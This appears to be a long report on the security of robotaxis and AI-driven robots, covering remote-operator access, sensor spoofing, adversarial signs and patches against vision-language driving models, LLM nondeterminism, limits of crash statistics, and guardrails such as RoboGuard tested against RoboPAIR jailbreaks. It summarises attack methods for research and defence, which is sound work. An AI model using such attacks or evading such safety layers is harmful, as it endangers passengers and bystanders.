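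**Software updates.** An update can replace any part of the driving system, so an attacker who could issue one would need no other channel. Companies also use updates to fix faults. In December 2025, Waymo told regulators it would update the software of 3,067 vehicles after its cars had passed stopped school buses. A forged update could reach just as many cars, so protecting the update channel matters more than protecting any single car.

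### Remote staff

Robotaxis sometimes request human help, and the response can change what the car does. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless truck operator, can give advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. Other companies sent similar letters but described different levels of control for their remote staff.

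In February, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. They answer questions or suggest paths, and the car can reject their advice. Specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo had never used this function outside training. According to Tesla's letter, its staff have much broader powers. They can change a robotaxi's path or destination, lock or unlock its doors and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can take over a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

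An attacker with a Waymo worker's access could therefore give false advice, while one with a Tesla worker's access could unlock a passenger's door or move the car. The 10 mph limit reduces the harm from a collision but doesn't stop an attacker from unlocking the doors. Both companies encrypt the connection to the car and require remote staff to log in with a physical security device. These are sensible protections against stolen passwords and outsiders on the network, but they don't stop an authorised employee from making a mistake.

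On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, as the law requires. The car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This is the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

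*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance to Markey that their cars reject dangerous advice. The incident does reveal a gap in that protection. A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors measure where the cyclist is. In Austin, the car requested help because it was unsure what the scene meant, so it had no confident interpretation to check the wrong answer against. The ability to refuse advice therefore protects best against errors that would cause a collision and much less against errors about what a scene means, which planted signs also exploit.

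Markey's office also says a slow connection may have given the worker outdated images. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A bus that had already stopped wouldn't look very different a quarter of a second later, so delay alone is an unlikely explanation. Delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make this dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla didn't disclose its delay.

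All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars get human help. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. If so, remote staff are mostly a backup, but outsiders can't check this. How often cars need help also matters for security, because an attacker might try to confuse many cars at once. If 5% of a fleet of 3,000 needed help at the same time, 70 remote staff would get 150 requests. The cars could keep driving or pull over safely without an answer, but they might block traffic while they waited.

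### Fooling the sensors of cars on sale

The best evidence on production vehicles comes from cars with driver assistance, which researchers can buy. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers of hazards. They projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. When they flashed a road sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications. Tesla has replaced its driving software since then, so the experiment doesn't establish how its current cars would react.

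Changing a real sign is a less reliable attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but they often failed against other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier laboratory studies had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory even when later images are unclear.

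A simple calculation shows how much memory can matter. Suppose a car takes n pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and an altered sign escapes recognition in each picture with probability p. If the car remembers any successful recognition, the attacker has to succeed in every picture. With independent pictures, the chance of that is

pⁿ

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is about 12%, although the attack works on 90% of individual pictures. Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. If a false sign is recognised with probability q in each picture, the chance of at least one recognition is

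1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.05 and n = 20, this probability is 64%. Requiring three recognitions in a row would reduce it to about 0.2%, but the car would react more slowly to real signs. The pictures aren't independent, because the same printed sign appears in all of them. A sign that fools the software from one position will often fool it from the next, so checking several pictures reduces the risk by less than calculated here.

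Cars apply the same idea to moving objects by tracking them from one moment to the next. A pedestrian who appears in one camera image and vanishes in the next is probably an error. A car with several sensors can also check whether the LiDAR or radar detected anything at the same spot. The designer has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, it is less likely to hit one that is hidden from some of its sensors, but it is also easier to stop with a false obstacle.

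An attacker can also fire laser pulses at a car's LiDAR to add false points to its picture or hide real ones. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) measured such attacks on nine older and newer LiDAR models and found a way to hide objects from newer ones. Earlier studies had mostly tested one old model and assumed attackers had abilities that nobody had confirmed on other models. The attacker needs special equipment and has to aim it at the car, and Waymo's cars could still detect the hidden object with cameras and radar. Attacking the LiDAR alone therefore doesn't give an attacker control of a robotaxi.

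### From one wrong answer to a wrong path

Tests of driving models are often open-loop, meaning they use a fixed set of pictures and the model's answer doesn't change the next picture. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding cars ignore whatever you do. In closed-loop testing, the car moves according to the model's decisions and other traffic reacts. DriveLM's result with CHAI signs came from open-loop testing.

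An attack can look weaker or stronger in closed-loop tests than in open-loop tests, and its open-loop success rate doesn't show which to expect. A car that misreads a sign at 40 metres may read it correctly at 20 metres and recover. But an early mistake can also put the car in a position its training didn't cover and make its next decision worse.

Lu Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked moving vehicles in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They designed adversarial patches without access to the target models' weights, using another VLM to find scenes likely to lead to dangerous decisions. On vehicles controlled by VLMs, the patches cut the route completion rate by 61%, and one vehicle drove straight into an obstacle vehicle that carried the patches. This is stronger evidence than tests in which VLMs answer questions about photographs, because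 the errors persisted long enough to cause a crash. But a VLM controlled these research vehicles without the protections that a Waymo has. In a Waymo, the VLM only advises a system that also has LiDAR, radar and a separate check on the path.

### Stopping a car by stepping in front of it

The easiest attack on a robotaxi requires no knowledge of its software. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab. He then ran alongside the car and tried again. It stopped each time, and a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

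The car did what it should, so there is no software flaw to repair. Someone could use the same behaviour to delay a rival's service, block a street or trap a passenger to rob them. Human drivers stop for pedestrians too, but a person who jumps in front of a human-driven car can't be sure the driver is paying attention or will stay calm. Jumping in front of a robotaxi becomes safer as robotaxis stop more reliably.

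It isn't completely safe, because no driving system can beat the braking distance. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A self-driving car travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) needs about 5 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. At 35 mph, it needs about 18 metres. The car will hit anyone who appears within its stopping distance unless it can steer around them.

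A Waymo struck a student at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the student had crossed quickly from between two stopped vehicles. According to the NTSB, the car braked before the collision. The student reported minor injuries. The student wasn't testing the car, but a prankster who relied on one to stop could be hurt in the same way.

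Operators can reduce what an attacker gains from blocking a robotaxi by letting the car drive away when there is a clear path and by connecting trapped passengers to a person who can call the police. The car's cameras may also help identify the attacker afterwards. These measures reduce the harm, but a determined group could still block a street. Making robotaxis more assertive would be a poor solution, because a car can't reliably tell a prankster from a child chasing a ball, and a mistake could kill the child.

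### Are roads easier to make safe than homes?

Barez argues that self-driving cars are a poor model for regulating AI robots because cars operate in a much more structured environment. Roads have maps, traffic laws and predictable shapes, and developers can test cars through millions of hours of simulation. Kitchens, schools and hospital rooms have no equivalent, so Barez thinks the methods that work for cars won't carry over to robots.

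The strongest support for this is that a car can do little besides steer, brake and accelerate, and most of the serious harm it can cause involves a collision. A validation layer can check the car's path for collisions without understanding why the car chose it. Checking a kitchen robot's movements is less useful, as Barez's kettle example shows.

Simulation is also more advanced for cars than for humanoid robots. Waymo (2026) says its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, and its new simulator can generate camera and LiDAR data for rare events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. This testing is better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because an attacker looks for cases the developer didn't simulate. Waymo also builds its driving system, simulator and automatic evaluator from the same foundation model. This is efficient, but if the shared model misreads a certain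 kind of sign, the evaluator might miss the error for the same reason. Waymo's separate safety checks and human experts may catch it.

The school bus case in Austin shows that a self-driving car can break even a clear rule. Texas law required every vehicle in that situation to stop, but the Waymo passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, most of them before the Waymo, so the traffic around the car set the wrong example. Road rules help a car only if it correctly recognises when they apply, and people often break them.

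Roads are worse for security than homes in one way, because a car must sometimes follow instructions from strangers. A failure can also be more violent. A two-tonne car at 35 mph has about 5,000 times the kinetic energy of Unitree's 41-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second.

Barez's comparison therefore holds for avoiding collisions, where a car's limited movements and accurate sensors make checking easier, but it is much less convincing for deciding whom to obey. Like a robot that reads a forged note in a kitchen, a car that reads a forged detour sign must determine whether to obey it, and a map of the road doesn't solve that problem.

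### What remains unshown for robotaxis

The most important open question is how far planted text can influence the VLM in a working robotaxi. Waymo's VLM can prompt a detour or a U-turn, so a sign that misled it might change the car's route. The validation layer checks for collisions and traffic violations, and a safe, legal U-turn would pass even if there was no reason to make it. Diverting or stopping a Waymo should therefore be easier than making it crash, but Waymo hasn't published tests of either.

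Less is publicly known about Tesla's system, including basic points such as how its network treats writing that isn't on an official road sign. Its cars also lack LiDAR and radar, so they have fewer independent ways to detect a false image. They may still be hard to hijack, because a network trained mostly to drive may pay little attention to written sentences. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o may be easier to attack because it reads well. If better reading does make a network easier to attack, the risk could grow as car makers add language abilities.

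The safety record of robotaxis isn't enough to determine how exposed they are to attack. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is good evidence of safety in ordinary traffic, but during those miles few people may have tried to mislead the cars with specially designed signs. The crash figures also wouldn't include an attack that sent cars down the wrong street or left them waiting at an imaginary roadblock.

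## Why does non-deterministic behaviour make safety hard to show?

Crash statistics, test drives and laboratory trials all serve to support a prediction that a machine that has behaved safely so far will keep doing so. When a language model runs the machine, three separate problems weaken that prediction, and people often lump them together as "unpredictability":

- *Random variation* means that identical input produces different behaviour on different occasions. This is non-determinism in the strict sense.
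- *Sensitivity* means that a tiny difference in the input produces a large difference in behaviour. DriveLM stopped for a sign in one set of colours and drove on when the same words had different colours.
- *Change over time* means that the machine in service is no longer quite the one that passed the test, because of a software update or something new in its memory.

Testers repeat a test exactly to check for random variation, alter it slightly to check for sensitivity, and rerun old tests on a new version of the system to check for change over time. A company that does only one of these can miss the other two problems.

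*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that ordinary software is largely predictable because programmers write its rules. An AI model instead learns from examples, and nobody can reliably predict what it will do with new input, even input very similar to those examples. A system can therefore behave well in testing and still misbehave in service.

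### Where random variation comes from

A language model calculates a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks lower-scoring candidates. Suppose a robot's planner has two candidates, "wait" with a score of 2 and "go" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "go" 27% of the time. At 0.5 it picks "go" 12% of the time, and at 0.2 only 0.7%. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the candidate with the highest score.

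Engineers call this random choice "sampling" and can make it repeatable. It uses a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that sampling gives the same result every time if the seed, model, input and arithmetic don't change.

Tests also have to use the same temperature as the product. If "go" is the dangerous choice, the robot will never make it in a test at temperature zero, but will make it about one time in four if it is sold with a temperature of 1.

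Even at temperature zero, the same request can get different answers because of rounding. A computer stores most fractions only approximately, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. In the number format that most programming languages use for fractions,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

On an imaginary computer that keeps only three significant digits, the order of addition can change the total. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238 and rounds that to 1,240. An experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* added the same eight numbers, whose correct total is zero, in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

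Many language models use number formats with only two or three significant digits, which saves time and memory but makes rounding errors larger. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision can reduce the differences between runs but can't guarantee identical results.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the order of addition changes between identical requests mainly because of how busy the server is. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Another customer's question to a chatbot can therefore change the last digit of the calculation behind a robot's next move, if both use the same server. A common explanation is that a graphics chip does many sums at once and combines them in whatever order they finish,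 but when Thinking Machines ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical down to the last digit.

A change in the last digit usually makes no difference, because the best candidate still has the highest score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the change matters when two candidates are almost tied. If "wait" scores 2.0001 and "go" scores 2.0000, a rounding error of 0.0002 can reverse their order. The model chooses each word based on the words before it, so the rest of the answer can differ too. When Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers.

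Many near-ties are harmless choices between synonyms, but a planner can also give stopping and going almost equal scores, so rounding can affect some of the decisions that testers most need to understand. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that common ways of testing AI models, including regression tests, wrongly assume that the same request always gets the same answer. A regression test checks that a new version of the software still does what the old one did. If the answer changes, the cause may be the update or just a busier server.

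A robot that runs its model on its own computer, one request at a time, avoids this problem because the batch size stays the same. A robot whose planner runs in a data centre usually has the problem, which is partly why Samarakoon and colleagues ran every combination in their fruit-sorting test ten times.

Developers can also write server software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines did this and got the same answer all 1,000 times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two training runs using a similar method gave identical results. Fixing the order slows the server somewhat, because it can't always divide up the work in the fastest way.

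### Noisy sensors and contact with the world

Even if a manufacturer removes all randomness from the model, the robot will almost never receive exactly the same input twice. Two photographs of a still table taken a second apart differ slightly, because the number of light particles reaching each pixel fluctuates. That number typically varies by about 1% when a pixel collects 10,000 particles on average, and by about 10% in a dim room where it collects only 100.

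A sensitive model can turn these small differences into different decisions. The robot then appears to behave randomly, even though each calculation is repeatable.

Physical contact makes the differences larger. A gripper that closes two millimetres off centre may tilt the cup, so the next photograph shows a tilted cup and the model makes a new plan. Hydari and Iqbal note that a small difference in a model's output can grow in the same way over an agent's successive actions. If a task takes 20 decisions and each has an independent 2% chance of differing from the rehearsal, the chance of at least one difference is

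1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Many of these differences don't matter, because a controller can correct a hand that is slightly out of place, but others have effects that can't be undone, such as spilling boiling water.

Hydari and Iqbal also point out that timing can change what an agent does, since a late reply from another program may trigger a retry or a backup plan. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, and people may still stand in different places than they did in the test.

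### What a clean test record can show

Because behaviour varies, testers have to repeat each test and estimate how often the machine fails. Suppose a car ignores a forged sign in all n trials. If it actually obeys the sign with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as long as the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

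p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is close when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the bound to a fleet that passes the sign 10,000 times a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the tests can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
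| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even after 3,000 clean passes, the fleet could therefore fail ten times a day. The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

Rare failures help the attacker more than the tester. If an attack works 1% of the time, ten trials will miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

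1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

On a busy road, those attempts may cost nothing, because every car that passes the sign is another attempt.

The trials must also be independent, and test drives often aren't. A hundred passes on one sunny afternoon reveal little about rain. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for observations that come in similar groups:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n_eff is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative, m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ measures how alike the trials within a group are, from 0 to 1. If a company makes 100 passes a day for 30 days and ρ is 0.1, its 3,000 passes are worth about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the fleet could fail 110 times a day instead of ten.

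### A deterministic model can be fooled just as well

Removing random variation doesn't make a car resistant to attack, and may even help the attacker. In a hypothetical example, Car A has a 1% chance of obeying any forged sign each time it passes one. Car B is deterministic, so it always obeys 1% of possible sign designs and never obeys the rest. On average, both cars obey 1% of forged signs.

Suppose Car A has a 1% chance of failing each time it passes any sign, while Car B fails every time on 1% of sign designs and never on the rest. If a tester drives each car past one sign 300 times, there is a 95% chance of seeing Car A fail but only a 1% chance of seeing Car B fail, because the test covers only one design. If the tester uses 300 different designs instead, the chance of seeing a failure is about 95% for either car.

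An attacker can do little to improve the odds against Car A, because every sign fools it just 1% of the time. With Car B, the attacker can get a car of the same make and test designs until one works, which takes about 100 designs on average. That design will then fool every car in the fleet.

Real machines combine both kinds of failure, and noisy sensors would make Car B less consistent. But the comparison suggests that unpredictability matters more than randomness, because nobody can say in advance which signs will fool the car, even if it always reacts to each sign in the same way. Attackers who compute an adversarial patch exploit this consistency.

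Determinism still helps engineers find the cause of an incident and check that their repair works, because they can replay the incident exactly. If a robot fails randomly 1% of the time, passing ten repeat tests after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired robot would probably have passed them too.

### Why an attacker breaks the argument from test miles

A company that drives many miles without trouble is estimating an average. If s is a type of situation, P(s) is how often it arises per mile and f(s) is the chance that the car fails in it, the failure rate per mile is

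F = Σₛ P(s) · f(s)

Ordinary driving samples situations in proportion to P(s). Testing this way works well for accidents, because the situations most common in testing will usually also be the most common in service. An attacker looks for a situation where f(s) is high and creates it deliberately, however rare it was before.

Suppose a certain sign always makes a car drive into a junction, but a sign like it appears by chance only once in a billion miles. A fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering one. Someone then puts up a printed copy at a junction that the fleet's cars pass all day. The car hasn't changed, and the company's average was correct for the roads where it was measured, but it is useless for predicting what the car will do at that junction.

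The company would need to drive about three billion miles for a 95% chance of encountering the sign at least once, and many other signs may work just as well.

Failures that attackers provoke can also recur and spread faster than accidental ones. After a car fails by chance, the same situation may not arise again for months, which gives the company time to fix the problem. An attacker who finds a sign that makes the car fail can use it again the same day, post it online, and look for a new one after the company fixes the fault. The failure rate can therefore rise overnight without any change to the car. According to Rescorla, people usually call accidental misbehaviour a safety problem and deliberately provoked misbehaviour a security problem, though the line between them is blurry.

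### What crash statistics do support

The best-known calculation about test miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND. It uses the formula for clean trials, with miles in place of trials. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

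Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles. They also found that a few million failure-free miles could be enough to establish safety with respect to injuries, which are much more common than deaths. They listed cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes.

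The distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 58 serious crashes, and Waymo had about 3. Luck could account for some of the difference, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 8.8 crashes, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

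Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a person wouldn't normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

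These results can't be extended to other robotaxis. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the institute couldn't calculate crash rates for the others. The study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), limits its findings to the driverless vehicles it examined.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compared Waymo's record to a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes this argument and replies that no one can trust the trend without billions of miles of driving. In response to the general objection about mileage, Waymo points out that certainty depends on the number of crashes and the size of the difference in crash rates, not on how far everyone else drives.

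Slotkin and Waymo have the better argument on injuries, but the sceptics are still right about deaths. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over Waymo's mileage, so a difference of one or two would prove little. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatalities alone.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that, at the rate Waymo was then driving, it would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. According to Waymo (2026), its total had just passed 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes less than a year and a half.

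Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every change to the cars' software, or to where they drive, could make past experience less relevant. Waymo's figures combine all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If Waymo changed the software every week, each version would drive about four million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes but fewer than one serious crash. A version no better than a human would therefore soon be noticeable, but a fault that caused only serious crashes could go unnoticed.

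Averages can also hide concentrated risks, which Koopman calls risk hot-spots. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes over its 271.3 million miles. If an attacker caused ten more at one junction, that junction would become very dangerous, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would only fall from 82% to 81%.

Koopman therefore expects society to compare robotaxis with people incident by incident, and rejects using net statistics for that comparison. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, disagrees. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident.

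Adkins is right about accidents, because you can learn almost nothing from a single crash about how often crashes happen. But a company can learn a lot from a single attack. If a sign sends one car the wrong way, it may do the same to the next, so the company should investigate immediately instead of waiting for the average incident rate to change.

Humanoid robots lack even a good unit for such statistics. One mile of city driving is roughly comparable to another in the same city, but an hour standing in a shop is very different from an hour pouring tea for a child. Time in service would therefore be a poor measure of a humanoid's safety unless the company also recorded what the robot was doing.

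### Which steps of a safety case fail

Companies can supplement crash statistics with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says its safety case divides up the possible hazards, sets criteria the system must meet, and assesses the evidence before the cars go into service. The company also checks each new software release against those criteria and treats the crash record as later confirmation that the process works.

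A safety case is better than counting miles because it can include simulations, design analysis and tests of rare dangers. But some of its steps are much harder when an attacker can send the machine any message. The table simplifies a safety case to five steps.

| Step | Accidents | Attacks through an open-ended interface |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the machine and its use | Possible | Possible, but new text in memory can change how the machine behaves |
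| List the hazards | Mostly possible | Possible for injuries, but not for every message that could cause them |
| Set an acceptable rate of harm | Possible | Possible, but the actual rate depends partly on the attackers |
| Test whether the machine meets it | Possible with enough trials | Clean trials cover only the attacks that testers tried |
| Show that the tests resemble real use | Possible if conditions match | Attackers look for conditions that the tests left out |

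The last step is the weakest. A company can show that its test routes have the same mix of junctions, weather and traffic as its service area, but it can't show that its test signs resemble those an attacker will make next year, because the attacker may design them to differ from the ones the company tested.

The company can make a narrower claim, such as that a given set of 500 signs misled the car in fewer than 1% of trials. This is useful evidence, especially if outsiders chose the signs. But it doesn't give a rate of harm in service, which would be

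harms per year = attempts per year × P(success) × P(harm | success)

Nobody can reliably forecast the number of attempted attacks, and the chance of success rises as attackers learn. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance that a successful attack hurts someone. It would predict one injury a year. If someone shares a sign design online that works half the time, and attempts rise to 10,000 a year, the prediction becomes 500 injuries a year.

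The company has the most control over the last factor, the chance that a successful attack causes harm. According to Rescorla, the current best practice for AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and try to limit the damage it can do. A safety case built this way needs good evidence that the limits will hold whatever the model does, but it doesn't need a prediction of how the model will respond to every possible message.

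## Can a separate safety layer contain a compromised model?

A safety layer is a mechanism separate from the AI model that limits or stops the machine's movements. Barez proposes zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical brake that works when the AI fails. Such layers can prevent many collisions even if an attacker controls the model completely. They are much less effective against harms that depend on what the robot is holding or whom it is serving, and they fail if the attacker can also access them.

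Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, explain that training the model to be safe isn't enough, because when the training fails, nothing stops an unsafe command from reaching the motors. They also argue that no single safeguard can cover every danger. A filter that uses only positions and forces can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a model that can recognize that danger reacts too slowly to prevent a collision.

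### Limits on speed, distance and force

The formula for a car's stopping distance, d = v·t + v²/(2a), also gives the smallest gap a robot must keep from a person who is standing still. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.375 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of 0.675 metres. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds it takes to stop, so the gap has to be about 1.8 metres.

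A safety layer can also turn the formula around and calculate a speed limit from the distance to a stationary person:

v_max = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same brakes, the speed limit is about 1.9 metres per second at a distance of one metre and 0.87 at 30 centimetres. The limit applies whatever the reason for the robot's movement, so a jailbreak or a planted sign that changes the plan doesn't change it. But the layer has to be fast. If it waited one second for a language model's output, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would need 1.875 metres to stop.

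A robot that halted at every limit would get little done. A safety filter instead changes each command as little as possible:

minimise over u: ‖u − u_model‖², subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now)

Here u_model is the command the model proposes and u is the command the motors receive. h, called a control barrier function, is the remaining margin, such as the distance to an obstacle minus the required gap. γ is the share of that margin the robot may use up in one step. If the margin is 10 centimetres and γ is 0.2, the next step must leave at least 8 centimetres and the one after that at least 6.4, so the margin can shrink but never reaches zero. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) used this kind of filter to steer a real robot arm around a bottle, and the arm still completed its task.

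*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that these corrections can push a VLA model into situations its training examples didn't cover, where it may perform worse. The paper's remedy is to train the model on more varied demonstrations.

Distance limits don't suit tasks that require contact, such as helping someone out of a chair. A force limit can help, but how well it protects depends on what the robot is holding. A 50-newton push from a flat palm, spread over 10 square centimetres, is gentle. The same push through one square millimetre of a knife's edge exerts 1,000 times the pressure, but a layer that measures only force would allow both. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, note that current standards focus on the force of collisions. Most tasks that involve contact therefore still require fences or similar equipment.

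### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also let a complex model run the robot while a simple controller stands ready to bring it to a safe state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that an alarm isn't enough for this, because the system needs a trusted backup and a condition for switching to it. One version works like this:

1. The model proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the robot would be after carrying it out.
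3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If it could, the motors receive the model's command. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose the robot in the example above receives a new command every 0.1 seconds and moves 0.15 metres in that time. When a person is 0.9 metres away, the next command would leave 0.75 metres between them. That is more than the 0.675 metres the robot needs, so the monitor allows the command. At 0.75 metres, the next command would leave only 0.6 metres, so the backup starts to brake.

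The monitor approves a command only if the backup can still stop the robot afterwards. This is true whichever model issues the command, including one with a backdoor. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, which can be short programs.

They also have to model the physics correctly. On a wet floor, the same robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need 1.425 metres to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-floor braking rate will switch much too late.

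### Checking the plan against written rules

Limits on movement won't stop a robot from walking slowly to a fire exit and blocking it. Preventing that requires checking the robot's plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents a checker called RoboGuard, developed by the team behind the RoboPAIR jailbreak.

The robot's designer first writes some general rules. The experiments used three, which told the robot to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places and objects. A language model reads the rules and the map, and turns each rule into precise conditions for that setting. If there is a person in region 2, one condition might be

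G ¬goto(region_2)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. A conventional program then goes through the plan one action at a time. It approves the plan if every condition holds, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets the conditions.

The language model that writes the conditions never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly. The program that enforces the conditions contains no AI, and Ravichandran and colleagues prove that it always follows them. RoboGuard's failures in their tests therefore came from missing or wrong conditions. In some trials, for example, writing the right conditions required recognising that a hammer could be a weapon.

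The simulation tests used ten wordings of each of seven harmful tasks in three environments, for 210 trials per attack. RoboPAIR succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's map and conditions, and adapt to them, succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still carried out all the safe tasks with RoboGuard in place. On a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to zero across 35 harmful requests. By the formula for clean trials, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

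A later comparison, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. It tested six checkers in a simulated home, using 300 harmful instructions, five kinds of jailbreak and GPT-4o as the planner. The table shows five of them, and its Llama Guard figures are for the version that reads only the text of the request.

| Checker | Attacks that ended in harm | Checking time per task |
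|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | none |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 0.0 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | under 1 s |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
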